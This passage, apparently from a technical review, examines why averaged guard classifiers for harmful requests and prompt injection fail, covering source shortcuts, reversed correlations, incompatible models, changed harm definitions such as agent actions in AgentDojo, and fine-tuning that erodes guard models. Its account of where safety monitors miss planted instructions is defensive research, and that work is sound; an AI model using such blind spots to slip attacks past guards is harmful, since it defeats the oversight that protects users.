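A linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same examples, avoided the shortcut. It flagged 0.3% of harmless Wikipedia text and caught every attack inside Wikipedia text. Szczepaniak and colleagues therefore suspect that fine-tuning whole encoders caused the problem, rather than the data. The encoders also read only the first 256 tokens of each document, which may have cut off attacks in the middle of long articles and left the source as the only clue. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the probe had the same limit and still did well.

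The team did not average any classifiers, so the effect of averaging has to be inferred. Based on the calculation in *WARM*, averaging several such encoders should preserve a shortcut they have all learned. Averaging checkpoints from the second half of Prompt Guard 2's run would probably also preserve it, because the shortcut was already strong after two epochs. Greedy selection by overall F1 could favour the ingredients that depend most on the shortcut.

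A developer can find this kind of shortcut by measuring the false-positive rate separately for each source of harmless requests. Choosing checkpoints by their results on the worst source instead of their overall F1 would have ruled out the later versions of Prompt Guard 2. Better data can also remove a shortcut. In an earlier version of the team's dataset, the attack examples were isolated sentences of about 20 words and the harmless documents had about 120, so a classifier could separate them almost perfectly by length. Inserting the attacks into documents removed this clue.

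### Correlations that reverse

A shortcut does more harm if its relation to the label reverses. For example, a classifier whose training data contained Chinese only in harmful requests may be used on a service where most Chinese requests are harmless.

Ramé and colleagues tested averaging on a reversal of this kind with ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. Each colour strongly predicts one of two labels in the training images and predicts the other in the test images. The table gives accuracy on the reversed images. For the first column, the researchers selected models using images like those in training. For the second, they used images from the reversed set, which a developer could not do with a truly held-out source.

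| Method | Selected on familiar images | Selected on reversed images |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| Output ensemble of 20 models | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Weight average of 20 models | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| IRM | 10.2% | 58.5% |
| Fishr | 10.1% | 58.9% |

With selection on familiar images, every method scored about 10%, which is what a classifier would score by using colour alone. Averaging 20 models made almost no difference because they had all learned to rely on colour. (The ensemble and weight average have identical figures in both columns, so the team may not have reselected their models for the second.)

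IRM, or invariant risk minimisation, penalises a model for relying on features whose relation to the label changes between training sources. Fishr is a related method. In figures that appear to come from earlier studies, both did much better than averaging, but only when the reversed images were used for selection, and even then they were not far above the 50% expected from guessing. So these methods still need data from the new source.

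These results are for images, but the explanation also applies to text. If developers know which feature is misleading, they can collect examples that break the correlation, such as harmless requests in Chinese. Otherwise, they can look for a group of requests on which all the ingredients do worse than chance. This is a stronger warning than ordinary low accuracy because it suggests the classifiers are using a feature that now predicts the wrong label.

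### Ingredients that solve the task in different ways

Averaging classifiers that avoid a shortcut with others that use it may not work. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* covers BERT classifiers that differ only in their random seed, which set the order of the training data and the starting values of the classification layer.

One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not, although it has the same words as the first sentence. The classifiers did similarly well on familiar sentence pairs. On a test set of pairs that share words but differ in meaning, some did well and others behaved as though word order did not matter.

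The researchers then measured the loss on familiar data along a straight line between the weights of two classifiers. The loss stayed low between two classifiers that handled word order well, and fairly low between two that handled it badly. But it rose in the middle of the line between a good one and a bad one. The researchers found similar groups among classifiers trained to recognise paraphrased questions. In a third task, judging grammar, classifiers outside the main group were very rare.

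Longer training did not reliably fix the weaker paraphrase classifiers. Those near the boundary between the groups sometimes moved towards the better group, but those well inside the weaker group became more firmly part of it.

As a result, averaging the weights of classifiers from different groups can produce a model with high loss that does worse than either original. Averaging within the weaker group may avoid this but keep the group's flaw. On the word-order test, interpolating between the weights of two weak classifiers lowered the loss but did not consistently improve accuracy.

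The paper suggests that such groups may explain why averaging has worked less well on text than on images, although the high learning rates in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments could also be responsible. Mismatched classification layers could also raise the loss between two models, but they cannot explain the groups, because classifiers within the same group also started with different classification layers and the loss between them stayed low.

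Request classifiers might divide in a similar way. "How do I stop my neighbour poisoning my dog?" and "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" have nearly the same words but need different labels. Classifiers from some training runs might learn to use the relation between the words, while those from other runs might react mainly to "poison". No study in this area seems to have tested this on requests.

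To check whether two ingredients are compatible, a developer can plot their performance along the line between them. The height of any barrier is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a straight line between the two endpoints:

barrier = max over α of [ L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B) ]

Here L is the loss on validation data and α runs from 0 to 1. In this invented example, ingredients A and B are compatible but A and C are not.

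| Share of A in the mixture | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when mixed with B | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Loss when mixed with C | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Halfway between A and C, the straight line would give a loss of 0.21, so the barrier is 0.45 − 0.21 = 0.24. Between A and B there is no barrier. Eight ingredients form 28 pairs, so testing only the midpoints takes 28 validation runs. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is also worth plotting, because the loss depends on the score scale.

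Low loss barriers between every pair of models do not guarantee a good average, because the loss can still rise at the centre of a group of three. A developer should therefore also test the full average. If the models form two separate groups, the developer can average within each group, choose between the averages using one held-out source, and run the final test on another. The developer can also combine the outputs of models from both groups in an ensemble.

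### A new definition of harm

Sometimes the classifiers learned their task correctly, but the task has since changed. For example, a health service might start blocking questions about medicine doses and sending them to a pharmacist. "Can I take ibuprofen after two glasses of wine?" was harmless under the old policy but should now be flagged. Classifiers trained well on the old policy will all label it harmless, and so will the model made by averaging their weights.

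In the theory of Ramé and colleagues, this kind of change adds to the bias by an amount equal to the mean of

(y_new − y_old)²

over the new requests. With labels of 0 and 1, this is simply the share of requests whose correct label has changed. If the new policy changes 10% of labels, a classifier that follows the old policy perfectly will be wrong on 10% of requests, and averaging more copies of it won't help.

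In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested a guard model on a definition of harm it was not built for. Ray used Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, to judge the actions of AI agents that send emails, make payments and edit files. On a small set of actions written for the study, the classifier flagged 85% of the policy violations and 9% of the permitted actions. On tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads, it flagged 54% of the planted instructions and 10% of the users' own tasks.

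Ray attributes the drop to the guard's definition of harm, which only partly covers violations by agents. The 54% is a rough estimate because AgentDojo supplied only 35 planted instructions, and its 95% confidence interval is about 38% to 70%. The two sets also differed in wording and subject matter, so the change of definition may not explain the whole drop.

Some planted instructions may look harmless without their context. An instruction to make a payment can be legitimate if it comes from the account holder and an attack if it comes from a stranger's web page. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with the same action and instruction, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted data. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion gave both versions the same score in 108 pairs, and one with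 half a billion did so in all 123.

A classifier that reads only the instruction has to give both versions the same score, so averaging several such classifiers can't separate the two versions. Ray generalizes this point using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. For any fixed information about a request, each level of recall has a lowest possible false-positive rate, and no ensemble using the same information can go below it. Averaging may bring a weak classifier closer to this limit, but lowering the limit requires more information, such as where the instruction came from.

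Combining models can still help with the remaining errors. Ray averaged the scores of three language models on AgentDojo and got an AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.814 for the best of the three. Ray combined the outputs of different models and used a small test set, so the result is only weak evidence about averaging the weights of similar models.

If the ingredients agree with one another but disagree with the new labels, the definition may have changed. In Ray's tests, models from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with AgentDojo's labels. But Ray notes that the models could also share the same blind spots. Someone who knows the new policy can distinguish a changed definition from shared blind spots by reviewing a sample of the disagreements. If the reviewer agrees with the labels and the old policy would have allowed the requests, the definition has changed.

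The developer then needs new labels, or a guard model that reads the operator's policy along with each request. A modest number of labels may be enough to retrain the final layer. Ramé and colleagues tested this on images of artworks, using models trained on other kinds of picture. After they retrained the final layer with labels for 20% of the artworks, accuracy was 68.0% for an ordinary fine-tuned model and 70.4% for a weight average of 20 models. The averaged model was therefore a better starting point, but in this test the style of the images changed while the labels kept their meaning.

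### Damage from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also make every ingredient worse than the guard model it started from. Write ingredient m as

θ_m = θ_0 + d + ε_m

where θ_0 is the original guard, d is the change that all the ingredients share and ε_m is the part specific to one run. Averaging shrinks the ε_m but leaves d as it was. If d includes damage to the guard's ability to recognise harm, the averaged classifier has the same damage.

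In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for words that indicate a refusal. They also tested a version of the training that penalises changes to the internal features that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

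| Guard model | Refusals before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After protected fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 15% | 25% |

Counting refusals is a poor way to test a guard model, so the collapse of Granite Guardian may be less serious than it looks. A guard model is meant to give a verdict, and a correct answer of "unsafe" might not count as a refusal. Before any fine-tuning, 90% of Llama Guard 3's outputs counted as neither refusing nor complying. The rise in its refusal rate from 5% to 15% is a difference of only two prompts.

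Several measures of Granite Guardian's internal representations also fell to exactly zero. The researchers see this as the complete loss of the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts, but it could also mean that the training run failed numerically. A larger test gives better evidence of damage in WildGuard. Across four benchmarks, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and fell to 3.6% after protected fine-tuning.

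The training data were also unusual for a request classifier. Alpaca teaches a model to follow instructions, while a developer adapting a guard would normally use requests with safety labels. A more realistic risk is that a developer fine-tunes a guard only on harmless requests from a new business. Every model in the average could then learn to answer "safe" more often.

Moving the weights part of the way back to the original guard, as in WiSE-FT, might help because it shrinks the shared change d. Suppose that fine-tuning lowers the logit margin of a harmful request from +2 to −1 in every ingredient, so they all miss it. It also lowers the margin of a harmless hospital question from +1 to −2, which corrects a false positive. If the margins change in a straight line and α is the share of the fine-tuned weights, they are

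harmful request: 2 − 3α

harmless question: 1 − 3α

With a threshold of zero, any α between one-third and two-thirds labels both requests correctly. Averaging the fine-tuned models without the original guard would leave the margins at −1 and −2, so the harmful request would still be missed.

Hossain and colleagues did not test this remedy, and a suitable α may not exist for a real model. In Hackmann's experiments, undoing part of the fine-tuning improved one classifier but made three others worse. Interpolation also could not repair a model whose weights had become unusable. Trying it takes little effort, though, because the developer already has both models and does not need to train another.

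To detect this damage, the developer can run the original guard and every ingredient on the same labelled safety requests, including kinds of harm that do not appear in the new training data. Hossain and colleagues also recommend monitoring internal measures such as the Fisher score, which is the distance between the two classes relative to the spread within each. But WildGuard's Fisher score rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01, while its refusals fell, so a developer monitoring only this score would have missed the problem. As a simple precaution, the developer can mix some of the original safety data into the new training set. The protected training method is another option.

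### Finding the cause of a failure

Several causes can produce the same drop in recall. The easiest first check is to compare the averaged classifier with the models it was averaged from on familiar data, because a failure there usually points to a problem with the averaging itself. If the averaged classifier does well on familiar data, the next check is to compare the original models' errors on the new requests, one source at a time.

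| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The average does worse than its ingredients on familiar data, and the loss rises between them | The ingredients are incompatible, or their classification layers do not match | Average only compatible ingredients, start every run from the same classification layer, or use an output ensemble |
| The average ranks requests well but flags too many or too few | The score scale has changed | Reset the threshold |
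| Nearly all the ingredients miss the same harmful requests by similar margins | A shared error | Add labelled examples of that kind, or a different kind of model |
| False positives are common in one source and rare elsewhere | A shared shortcut | Add examples that break the correlation, and select models by their worst source |
| Every ingredient does worse than chance on one group of requests | A correlation has reversed | Collect labelled examples from that group and retrain |
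| The ingredients agree with one another, but a reviewer applying the new policy disagrees with them | The definition of harm has changed | Relabel and retrain, or use a guard model that reads the policy |
| The same text needs different labels in different contexts | The classifier lacks information | Include the context in its input |
| Every ingredient does worse than the original guard on older safety tests | Damage from fine-tuning | Restore some of the original safety data, and test interpolation towards the original guard |
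| Precision falls while recall and the false-positive rate stay the same | Harmful requests have become rarer | Reconsider the threshold and the number of reviewers, since the classifier itself has not become worse |
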